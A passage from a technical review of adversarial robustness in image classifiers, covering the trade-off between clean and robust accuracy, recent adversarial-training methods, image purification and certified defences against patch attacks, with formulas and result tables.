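| Training | Weights | Mean squared error, clean | Mean squared error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 14.4 |
| With the attacked example | (1, 1, 2) | 10 | 10 |
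| Robust self-training | (1.8, 0.2, 2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Correct information has made predictions on clean inputs worse because the learning method favors small weights regardless of how much each feature varies. With one more labelled example, (1, 0, 0), both kinds of training would find the true rule and the trade-off would disappear.

More labels aren't strictly necessary, however. Inputs without answers are enough to show that x₂ varies much more than x₁, so that an error in its weight is expensive. Robust self-training uses them in three steps. It trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, lets that model label a large number of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on everything. In the regression, this amounts to choosing the weights whose predictions stay closest to the ordinary model's on typical inputs, among all weights that fit the labelled data and are immune to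 the attack:

$$\min_{w}\; w_1^2 + 9\,w_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_1 + w_2 = 2$$

The solution puts most of the weight on x₁, where it belongs.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this procedure never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and that its error under attack equals its clean error. The true rule fits the data and is unaffected by the attack, so it is one of the permitted solutions. These solutions form a flat set, so moving from the ordinary model to the nearest point in the set can't increase the distance to the true rule.

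Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a related result for classification. In a simple model with normally distributed data, robust accuracy ordinarily requires more labelled examples than clean accuracy does, but unlabelled examples can make up the whole difference. They also collected 500,000 unlabelled images to accompany CIFAR-10, which Raghunathan and colleagues used to measure both kinds of accuracy at ε = 8/255:

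| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |

Robust self-training reduces the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6, measured against an ordinarily trained model that also had the extra unlabelled images. The images therefore removed roughly two-fifths of the original loss, and they raised robust accuracy by nearly 13 points. Measured against an ordinary model trained without the images, the loss is 3.4 points, but this understates it because the images improve ordinary training too.

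Robust training on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the number of labelled images grows, and they take this as a sign that the loss might disappear with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the loss appear only as the dataset grew. Both findings could be right, because in a theoretical study that Raghunathan and colleagues cite, the loss for a weak attacker first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. For an attacker strong enough to change the true answer, the loss never disappears.

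That last condition limits how far the explanation applies to stickers. A sticker on a cheek leaves the person's identity unchanged, so training on more photographs of faces might remove any loss of clean accuracy, as using the full training set seems to have done for patch training on ImageNet. But if a sticker hides the only digit that determines the correct label, more data can't recover it.

### Changing the definition of robustness

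Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the quantity that adversarial training minimizes. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of label y for image x, and q(y|x) the model's estimate of it. The usual robust error compares the model's estimate on the attacked image x′ with the true probabilities for the original image x:

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x')\big)$$

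Here B(x) is the set of images the attacker can reach, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Minimizing this error pushes the model to give the same probabilities throughout B(x), even where the true probabilities vary.

For example, suppose two equally common pictures are within the attacker's reach of each other. The first has a 90% probability of being a cat, and the second has a 60% probability. The model that minimizes the usual robust error gives both pictures a 75% probability of being a cat. A model that gives the true probabilities has a higher robust error, so by this measure a perfectly accurate model is not perfectly robust.

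Pang and colleagues propose a self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which compares the model with the truth at the attacked image:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x')\,\|\,q(\cdot|x')\big)$$

A model that gives the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so it is both as accurate as possible and perfectly robust by definition.

Whether this solves the problem depends on whether an attack can change the most likely label. In the earlier example, the model with zero SCORE labels the picture that is a cat with probability 90% "cat" and the one that is a dog with probability 80% "dog". If an attacker turns the first picture into the second, the model still outputs "dog" for something that was probably a cat, but this no longer counts as an error under SCORE. Similarly, if a sticker turns a "30" sign into an "80" sign, the car still drives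 too fast even though the definition no longer contains a conflict.

If the most likely label stays the same throughout B(x), this does not happen. Pang and colleagues make this assumption when they test their models, so their robust accuracy has its usual meaning. But under the same assumption, the usual robust error is not a fundamental obstacle to accuracy, because an average of probabilities that all favour "cat" still favours "cat". With unlimited data and a large enough network, the smoothing distorts the model's confidence but need not change its answers. A better training objective can still help a network learn from limited data, but that is different from removing an unavoidable trade-off.

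SCORE is also hard to minimize directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of real images. Pang and colleagues showed that if a proper distance D replaces the KL divergence, the two errors can differ only by a limited amount:

$$\big|R^{D}_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \;\le\; R^{D}_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R^{D}_{\text{usual}} + C$$

C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the attacker's reach. Reducing the usual error helps at first, but reducing it below C makes the model's predictions smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional demonstration with C of about 0.12, SCORE fell until the usual error reached C, then rose.

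In their experiments on photographs, Pang and colleagues kept the usual robust error and replaced the KL divergence with a squared error. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.3 points over five runs and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. The gain could come from the squared error itself, so it is not strong evidence for the new definition. They accept that a trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

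If varying label probabilities cause much of the trade-off, the loss of accuracy should be concentrated in ambiguous images. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) found some support for this in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*. They ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often the network classified the attacked version correctly during adversarial training. The lowest-ranked images tended to look ambiguous or to fit their labels badly. Adversarial and ordinary training gave similar clean accuracy when they used only the top half of the ranking, but training on the bottom half produced a clear trade-off.

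Part of this may arise because removing ambiguous images also weakens the undefended model used as the baseline. Under ordinary training, the bottom half gave higher clean accuracy than the top half. Dong and colleagues suspect that the regions an attacker can reach around ambiguous images of different classes overlap. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured rule this out for the training images themselves, but it could be true of images outside the dataset.

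### How far the decision boundary moves

The distance argument needs empty space between the classes. Morris and colleagues instead study distributions in which images occur everywhere and one class gradually gives way to the other. They bound how far robustness moves the decision boundary, with a bound of order √ε in general and ε for a smooth boundary. Their result therefore applies to cases that Yang and colleagues' theorem does not cover.

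The square root arises when the boundary has a sharp corner. Rounding off the corner shortens the boundary, so fewer inputs lie within the attacker's reach. Rounding with radius r reduces robust error by an amount proportional to εr and, in two dimensions, increases clean error by an amount proportional to r³. These effects balance when r is proportional to √ε. A smooth boundary moves by only about ε.

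Morris and colleagues call this displacement geometric accuracy, and it is not an error rate. Under their assumptions, though, one can derive a bound on the clean error from it. Suppose the boundary moves by at most w. The robust classifier then differs from the most accurate one only in a strip whose width is proportional to w. At the original boundary both labels are equally likely, and within the strip the difference between their densities is also at most proportional to w. Multiplying the two gives

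$$\text{extra clean error} \;\lesssim\; w^2 \;\sim\; \begin{cases} \varepsilon & \text{if } w \sim \sqrt{\varepsilon} \\ \varepsilon^2 & \text{if } w \sim \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Clean error grows more slowly than the decision boundary moves, because the inputs whose predicted label changes are those on which even the best classifier does barely better than chance.

The bound gives no comparable guarantee for robust accuracy. An input within ε of the boundary can still be attacked no matter how little the boundary has moved, so a task with many such inputs has low robust accuracy even with the most robust classifier.

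The bound is also too loose to predict how much clean accuracy is lost on photographs, because its constant grows with the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so at ε = 8/255 the permitted displacement in the smooth case would be about 96 even if all the other factors equalled one, but no two images can differ by more than 1 in any pixel. The theorem offers no guarantee for patches, since a sticker may change the pixels it covers by any amount.

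### Classifiers that exist and classifiers that training finds

Yang and colleagues infer from their theorem that the trade-off comes from current training methods. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) reply in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that the robust classifier may exist but be too complicated for any network of practical size to represent.

For N separated training images with d pixel values each, a network with roughly N × d parameters can classify every training image robustly. For a dataset of CIFAR-10's size, that is about 150 million parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is large but feasible.

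Robust accuracy is much harder to achieve on new images. Li and colleagues proved that for some separated data, high robust accuracy on new inputs requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d. This holds however small the attack is, even when a flat boundary separates the classes, so that a very small network could have perfect clean accuracy. If the data have only k underlying degrees of freedom, the required size is exponential in k instead of d. The network can then be much smaller if k is small, but nobody has established how small k is for photographs.

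The gap between the two requirements matches what Yang and colleagues observed, which was 93% robust accuracy on training images and 43.5% on test images. The match doesn't prove that network size caused the drop, because the exponential requirement applies to the worst data that satisfy the assumptions, and photographs may be far more regular. The theorem also limits only robust accuracy, so it explains why robustness is hard to achieve more directly than why pursuing it lowers clean accuracy.

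*The Price of Robustness* (2026) builds on an earlier "law of robustness", under which a model needs many more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to merely fit it. Earlier versions of the law relied on the Lipschitz constant, which is not defined for a classifier whose output jumps from one label to another. The paper instead uses stability, roughly the distance from inputs to the decision boundary, and again finds that stable classifiers need far more parameters than fitting the data requires.

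Even a large enough network might not learn a robust classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to find and a reasonable number of examples is enough to identify a robust one, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find the robust one. Such algorithms learn only from averages over the data, as many forms of gradient descent effectively do. On such a problem, more images or a larger network would not be enough without a different kind of training algorithm.

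## Methods that claim to recover clean accuracy under small perturbations

On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, plain adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 by about 12 points. Several recent papers claim to recover part of this loss by changing what the network is trained to do. DUCAT appeared to recover half of it and make the network more robust, but an attack published in 2026 reduced its robust accuracy to well below that of plain adversarial training. AR-AT recovers about two-fifths of the loss and has held up under AutoAttack, while RPAT and RAAT recover less than a tenth.

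### Dummy classes for attacked images

Adversarial training normally trains a network to label an attacked picture of a cat "cat". In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspected that this is too strict. They trained networks with four existing methods and found that the networks mostly failed on the same images. Up to 40% of attacks on CIFAR-10 images succeeded against all four methods.

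DUCAT pairs every real class with a dummy class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. Late in training, the label for a clean cat image becomes 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", and the label for an attacked one becomes "dummy cat". At test time both answers count as "cat", so the network can treat clean and attacked images differently without making an error. Clean accuracy rose from 82.92% with plain adversarial training to 88.81%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 58.61%.

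AutoAttack, however, only tries to push the true class out of first place. The easiest way to do that is to raise the score of "dummy cat", which the defence then converts back to "cat". Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, point out that a real success requires some other class to beat both scores. If zᵢ is the network's score for class i, y is the true class and K is the number of real classes, the condition is

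$$\max(z_y,\; z_{y+K}) \;<\; \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

Yu and colleagues' attack, DAWA, targets both scores at once and puts more weight on whichever is currently higher. It cut DUCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 29.52%, about 17 points below plain adversarial training. In three steps, it lowered robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did in 4,900. Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT with three training methods on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In all six cases, the network was less robust than one trained with the same method but without dummy classes.

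Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker with full access to the network would still not know which dummy class belongs to which real class, because the list of pairs is kept outside the network and can be shuffled. This protection is weak because the network learns to give a clean picture of a cat a 25% share of "dummy cat". An attacker could probably work out the pairs by checking which dummy class scores highest on a few ordinary pictures.

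The DUCAT paper also tested attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which did less damage than untargeted ones. But those attacks had only ten steps, and a random target is often hard to reach. When DUCAT started five epochs earlier in training, accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 20 points lower than under the ten-step attack, which suggests that the network had partly learned to recognize its training attack.

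### Smoother changes in the network's scores

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, examined the attacked images that an adversarially trained network still misclassifies. The successful attacks had changed the network's scores less than the unsuccessful ones had. Wang and Liu conclude that training puts too much weight on keeping the scores constant for difficult images, which misplaces the decision boundary. A simpler explanation is that an image that starts near the boundary needs only a small change in scores to cross it.

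Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty to adversarial training. Let x be a clean image, x′ its attacked version, x̄ the image halfway between them, and z the network's scores. With the default settings, the penalty is proportional to

$$\Big\|\, z(\bar{x}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(x) + z(x')\big) \Big\|^2$$

The penalty is zero if the scores at the halfway point are the average of those at the two ends. This is true when the scores change at a steady rate, but also when they don't change at all, so the penalty allows the smooth change that Wang and Liu want without requiring it.

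RPAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%. But when combined with MART, a form of adversarial training that emphasizes misclassified images, it lowered clean accuracy from 77.93% to 75.44%.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack one-tenth the usual size can make it misclassify. Changing the strength of the training attack on these images affected clean accuracy but had almost no effect on robustness. Weakening the training attack on all other images made the network much less robust.

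The method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and flipping, and attacks both. It then blends the attacked copies and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. This is meant to align the input with the network's internal representation (its latent space), so that a small change in the image produces a proportionate change in the representation.

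RAAT reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack. Consistency-AT, an older method that trains a model to make similar predictions on two attacked copies of an image, reached 83.42% and 47.72%. The differences are about as large as the standard deviation across three training runs, so they could be due to chance.

Small differences between papers are also hard to interpret. Wang and Liu report 82.63% clean and 51.00% robust accuracy for a version of RPAT on another network, PreActResNet-18, but the RAAT paper lists 82.27% and 50.75%. RAAT's clean accuracy on that network is 0.49 points higher than RPAT's by the RAAT paper's figures, and 0.13 points higher by Wang and Liu's.

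### Separate normalization for clean and attacked images

In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) obtained a larger gain by changing the network's normalization layers. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over a batch of images. These statistics differ between clean and attacked images, so a layer that handles both uses statistics that average over both kinds and may not fit either.

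During training, AR-AT uses one set of normalization layers for clean images and another for attacked ones, and shares all other parameters. At test time it uses the set for attacked images on every input, so it doesn't require detecting which images are attacked.

AR-AT also pulls the internal representation of an attacked image towards that of the clean image, but not the reverse. When the pull worked in both directions, it conflicted with the goal of classifying images correctly for more than 40% of the network's parameters. The two changes work best together:

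| Version (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way pull, shared normalization | 82.93 | 46.50 |
| One-way pull only | 82.47 | 45.21 |
| Separate normalization only | 84.35 | 47.96 |
| Both changes | 85.51 | 49.30 |
| Full method, with further refinements | 87.82 | 49.02 |

Waseda and colleagues also tested a trained network with the normalization layers meant for clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. All other parameters were the same, so the choice of normalization layers alone caused both changes. A system that could detect attacked images could switch layers to get the higher clean accuracy and keep the robustness, but attackers would then try to fool the detector. The method also depends on batch normalization, which standard vision transformers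 don't use.

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar conflict by changing the direction of a training step when the clean and adversarial goals disagree. Clean accuracy rose from 82.39% to 86.59%, but the robustness figures look too high. Accuracy under PGD was 74.42% at 8/255 and still 70.33% at 32/255, although a perturbation limit four times as large should lower accuracy far more. In the DUCAT experiments, AutoAttack at 32/255 reduced a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 0.39% accuracy. PGD therefore probably missed perturbations that would have fooled the model. AutoPGD, a stronger version, lowered accuracy to 63.01% at 8/255 and 44.55% at 32/255.

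### How much of the loss each method recovers

The table compares the four methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is under the strongest reported attack, which is DAWA for DUCAT and AutoAttack for the rest. The papers mainly compare their methods with other adversarially trained networks, so the table uses a round 95% for the clean accuracy of ordinary training, close to the 95.2% that Raghunathan and colleagues measured for another network. The break-even rates assume that the ordinary network misclassifies every attacked image.

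| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean loss recovered | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 95 | about 0 | – | – |
| Plain adversarial | 82.92 | 46.74 | 0% | 21% |
| DUCAT | 88.81 | 29.52 | 49% | 17% |
| RPAT | 83.20 | 48.00 | 2% | 20% |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 6% | 19% |
| AR-AT | 87.82 | 49.02 | 41% | 13% |

If ordinary training reached 94% or 96% instead, AR-AT's share would be 44% or 37%, and the methods would rank in the same order.

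DUCAT recovers the most clean accuracy, but it never has the highest overall accuracy in this table. AR-AT has higher overall accuracy once about 5% of images are attacked, and below that rate the ordinary network is more accurate than either method.

AR-AT's gain in robustness depends on the baseline. The gain is 6.6 points over the 42.42% that Waseda and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training, but 2.3 points over the 46.74% in the table. Its clean accuracy also has a precedent. In their comparison of earlier methods, Wang and colleagues list VFD, which trains a robust network to imitate the features of an accurate one, at 88.30% clean and 46.60% robust accuracy on the same kind of network.

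### Larger networks and synthetic images

A larger network reduces the loss of clean accuracy even without a new training objective. In the DUCAT experiments, replacing ResNet-18 with WideResNet-28-10, which has about three times as many parameters, raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 82.92% to 87.49% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 50.96%. The gains were smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose from 46.32% to 47.79% and robust accuracy from 17.07% to 20.00%.

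New training objectives can add to the gains from larger networks. On the similar WideResNet-34-10, AR-AT reached 90.06% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy with the network's weights averaged over training. RPAT with weight averaging had slightly higher robust accuracy on the same network, at 54.97%, but lower clean accuracy, at 86.76%.

Extra training images made a bigger difference to robustness. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier method that combined TRADES with a million images generated by a diffusion model. On WideResNet-28-10, it had 91.12% clean accuracy and 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.35% and 51.88% for TRADES without the extra images. Some of the improvement is due to longer training, since that method made at least 400 passes through the data instead of 130.

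The remaining loss of clean accuracy is about 4 points, measured against 95%. This may be an underestimate, because an ordinary network might also improve with a million more images. The approach also takes considerable computing time. Training a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 can take 30 hours on a data-centre graphics card, while adversarial training of a ResNet-18 takes about four hours on a consumer card.

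### Purification before classification

Purification leaves the model unchanged, but it lowers clean accuracy if it removes details the model needs. Lin and colleagues compared Divide-and-Conquer, the purifier described earlier, with SSNI and DiffCAP on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They chose settings using 250 questions and tested the purifiers on separate ones.

| Purifier | Image size | Clean cost, first questions (points) | Clean cost, separate questions (points) |
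|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer | reduced to 256 × 256 | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | original | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| SSNI | original | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| DiffCAP | original | −0.8 | −0.1 |

The largest drop in clean accuracy comes mostly from shrinking the photograph, which makes small lettering unreadable. Divide-and-Conquer's official version shrinks images because its diffusion model works at a fixed size, but the purifier can instead process the original image in overlapping tiles. The first two rows also differ in that each answer was decided by a vote over eight runs for the shrunken images and 20 for the originals. On the web-shop pages, where both versions combined four runs in the same way, clean accuracy fell by 16.5 points with shrinking and 3.0 without.

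A purifier that did nothing would lose no clean accuracy, so a small loss does not show that a purifier works. On 60 shop pages with a visibly altered product photo, the agent chose correctly 85.0% of the time with Divide-and-Conquer at original size. With JPEG compression, coarser colours or added noise, it chose correctly at most 40.0% of the time at settings that lost no more clean accuracy than the purifier. With the heaviest JPEG compression, it chose correctly 68.3% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

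The attackers in this test knew the agent's model but not the purifier, so 85.0% may overstate the defense's robustness. Purification is also slow. Each run of the faster Divide-and-Conquer version took 1.41 seconds on a TextVQA image, so a vote among 20 runs takes nearly half a minute.

### Transfer to patches and textures

The published tests of DUCAT, RPAT, RAAT and AR-AT use small perturbations, not patches or adversarial textures, so it is unknown whether these methods' gains carry over to physical attacks. The shop-page test of purification is somewhat closer to a physical attack, because the attacker altered only one product photo on the page. But the attacker could change each pixel by at most 64/255, and a purifier that removes such limited changes might leave a bold sticker intact.

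Some of the mechanisms would also need to change to work with patches. RPAT's halfway image would show a half-transparent sticker, and there is little reason to want the network's scores to change steadily as a sticker becomes more opaque. RAAT picks out images whose predicted label a very weak attack can change, so a patch version would need another way to define a weak attack, such as one that uses a smaller patch.

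AR-AT's separate normalization would be easier to adapt, since patched images can have their own normalization layers just as slightly perturbed ones do. But there might be little clean accuracy to recover, because Rao and colleagues' patch training already preserved it when patches stayed out of the centre.

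## Certified patch defences on ImageNet

Patch training can preserve clean accuracy, but a stronger attack may later show that the network is less robust than it seemed, as happened with Rao and colleagues' method. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no patch of a stated size can change the answer. In 2020, providing this guarantee lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 30 percentage points. A year later, the loss was about 1 point for a square patch covering 2% of the picture, but the defended model needed far more computing time.

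### Votes from narrow bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, trained a network to classify an image from one vertical band, with the rest blanked out. On ImageNet, the images were 299 pixels wide and the bands 25, so each band showed about 8% of the image. The defence runs the network on all 299 possible bands, including those that wrap around the edge. Each band votes for every class whose score passes a threshold, or for none if no score does, and the class with the most votes wins.

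A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 bands of width s. At worst, each of these bands takes one vote away from the leading class and gives one to a rival. If class c has n_c(x) votes on the clean picture x, no patch can change the answer as long as

$$n_c(x) \;>\; \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'}(x) + 2(m+s-1)$$

A 42 × 42 patch, which covers 2% of the image, can touch 66 bands, so the top class must lead by more than 132 votes for the prediction to be certified. Earlier smoothing defences classified a random sample of altered images, so their guarantees held only with high probability. This method has few enough bands to check every one, which makes its guarantee certain. It is called derandomized smoothing for this reason.

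Widening the bands raises clean accuracy because each band contains more of the object, but it lowers certified accuracy because a patch touches more bands. For 5 × 5 patches on MNIST's handwritten digits, bands 2 pixels wide gave 96.8% clean and 53.2% certified accuracy. With bands 9 pixels wide, clean accuracy rose to 98.8% and certified accuracy fell to 8.2%.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi's defence achieved 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% clean accuracy, about 31 points higher. If the undefended network fails on every attacked picture, the defended one is more accurate overall when more than 69% of pictures are attacked. The true threshold may be lower, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

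### Small receptive fields

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) limited the patch's influence with a single run of the network. A convolutional network computes many features, each from one region of the picture, called its receptive field. In a ResNet-50 this region measures 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than the picture, so a small patch falls within the receptive field of most features. In the paper's tests, an adversarial patch covering 3% of the picture raised the share of ResNet-50 features that pointed to a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%, and 99.9% of the final answers were wrong.

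PatchGuard uses BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters and receptive fields of only 17 × 17 pixels. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide, and neighbouring fields s pixels apart, the patch can change only the features inside a square window with sides of

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features. With fields 8 pixels apart, for example, a 32-pixel patch can change at most 6 × 6 features.

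An ordinary network averages its features, so a patch that corrupts only a few of them can still outweigh the rest. To prevent this, PatchGuard sets negative evidence for each class to zero, removes the window with the most evidence for that class, and adds up what is left. Suppose an attacker uses a patch to add evidence for "toaster". The defence removes either the patch's window or another with at least as much evidence for "toaster", so the class ends up with no more evidence than it had outside the patch's window.

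The true class can lose evidence from two windows, the one the patch corrupts and the one the defence removes. PatchGuard certifies an image if, for every possible patch position, the true class still has at least as much evidence as any other class can reach. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, certified accuracy was 26.0%. Clean accuracy was 54.6%, which is 21.5 points lower than that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

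Small receptive fields reduce accuracy because many objects are recognizable only from how their parts fit together. A 17-by-17-pixel square may show fur or part of a wheel, but not the shape of the animal or vehicle, and adding up many such squares doesn't recover the shape. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on undefended networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 80.1% accuracy, while BagNets with receptive fields of 45, 33 and 17 pixels reached 74.7%, 73.0% and 67.3%, so the smallest receptive field lowered accuracy by 12.8 points.

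Adding a newer masking procedure to the 17-pixel network lowered clean accuracy by only another 1.9 points, to 65.4%, and gave a certified accuracy of 44.1%. Both figures are well above PatchGuard's with the same receptive field. Better training probably explains much of the difference in clean accuracy, so some of PatchGuard's loss of clean accuracy was avoidable even with small receptive fields.

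### Transformers that skip the hidden part

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept Levine and Feizi's voting scheme but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts the picture into squares, here 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the square's content and position. In every layer, each token can draw on information from all the others.

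Transformers suit pictures that are mostly blank. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring pixels first and needs many layers to connect distant ones, so much of its computation goes to blank pixels. A transformer can connect the top and bottom of a visible band in its first layer, and it can leave out tokens that are entirely blank. A band 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the 14 columns of tokens, so the network processes 28 or 42 tokens instead of 196. Leaving out tokens mainly makes the network faster and hardly changes accuracy. The gain in accuracy comes from the transformer's better use of the visible pixels.

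With 19-pixel bands and a 32 × 32 patch (2% of a 224 × 224 picture), the networks compared as follows.

| Network | Clean accuracy, undefended (%) | Clean accuracy, smoothed (%) | Clean cost (points) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 24.6 | 18.3 |
| ViT-S, similar in size | 79.9 | 63.5 | 16.4 | 31.6 |
| ViT-B, larger | 81.8 | 69.3 | 12.5 | 38.3 |

Salman and colleagues then widened the bands to 37 pixels at test time without retraining. The smoothed ViT-B's clean accuracy rose to 73.2%, while its certified accuracy stayed at 38.2%. Wider bands raise the required lead from more than 100 votes to more than 136 out of 224, but each vote is more likely to be correct. On ImageNet, these two effects nearly cancelled out.

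*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* describes the smoothed ViT-B's clean accuracy as only 3 points below that of a non-robust ResNet-50. The same ViT-B without smoothing is a fairer baseline, and smoothing lowers its clean accuracy by 8.6 points. The smoothed model also took 62 times as long to run. A faster version, which used 19-pixel bands at only every tenth position, took about 3.4 times as long as the undefended ViT-B and had 68.3% clean and 36.9% certified accuracy.

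### PatchCleanser's masks

Band smoothing shows the network a small part of the picture and hides the rest. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead covers a small part and lets an ordinary network see everything else. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker can't influence the answer. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they have to try masks all over the picture and then work out which answer to trust.

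The set of masks must be covering, which means that for every permitted patch position, at least one mask hides the entire patch. Along one side of the picture, masks m pixels wide and s pixels apart cover any patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks per side, PatchCleanser uses

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

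With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at pixel 32 just fits under the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 fits under the second. Six positions in each direction give 36 square masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

The defence then works in up to three steps:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks to the picture separately and classify the results. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
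2. If they don't, note the most common answer and go through the masks that gave a different one. Keep each such mask in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify the 36 results. If they all agree, return that answer.
3. If no mask passes the second step, return the most common answer from the first.

Suppose a sticker makes the network label a photograph of a dog "toaster". The network outputs "dog" under the mask that hides the sticker but may output "toaster" under all 35 others, so a simple vote could be wrong. In the second step, the defence keeps the mask that gave "dog" and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. The sticker stays hidden throughout, so if the network can recognize the dog with two parts of the picture covered, all 36 answers are "dog" and the defence returns "dog".

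The attacker could also design the sticker so that the model answers "cat" under one of the other masks, which leaves at least some of the sticker visible. When the second mask hides the sticker, the answer changes back to "dog", so the 36 answers disagree and the defence rejects "cat".

### Why two masks are enough

The proof needs one condition on the clean picture x with correct label y. The network F must give the correct answer under every pair of masks from the set M:

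$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in M$$

Here ⊙ blanks out the pixels under a mask. The two masks in a pair may be the same, so the condition also covers single masks.

Let x′ be the picture with any permitted patch added, and let m* be a mask that hides the patch. The two pictures differ only under m*, so they become identical once m* is in place. A wrong answer would have to come from one of the three steps:

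- The first step returns a wrong answer only if all the masks agree on it. But m* gives the correct answer, so they can't.
- The second step returns a wrong answer only if some mask m gives it and all the second masks agree. One of those second masks is m*. With m and m* both in place, x′ is identical to x, and the condition guarantees the correct answer, so the second masks disagree.
- The third step returns a wrong answer only if the most common answer is wrong. In that case m*, which gives the correct answer, is among the masks that the second step examines. With m* in place, every second mask also gives the correct answer, so the defence would have returned it before reaching the third step.

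The defence therefore always returns y. This holds however the attacker designs the patch and whatever the attacker knows. The argument is a practical counterpart of the two-patch condition for a perfect classifier, except that an existing network must recognize the object from what two masks leave visible.

Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy by checking the condition on labelled test pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of these pictures that no permitted patch can make the model misclassify. The check can't certify a new, unlabelled picture, because it requires the correct label.

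### A clean cost of less than one point

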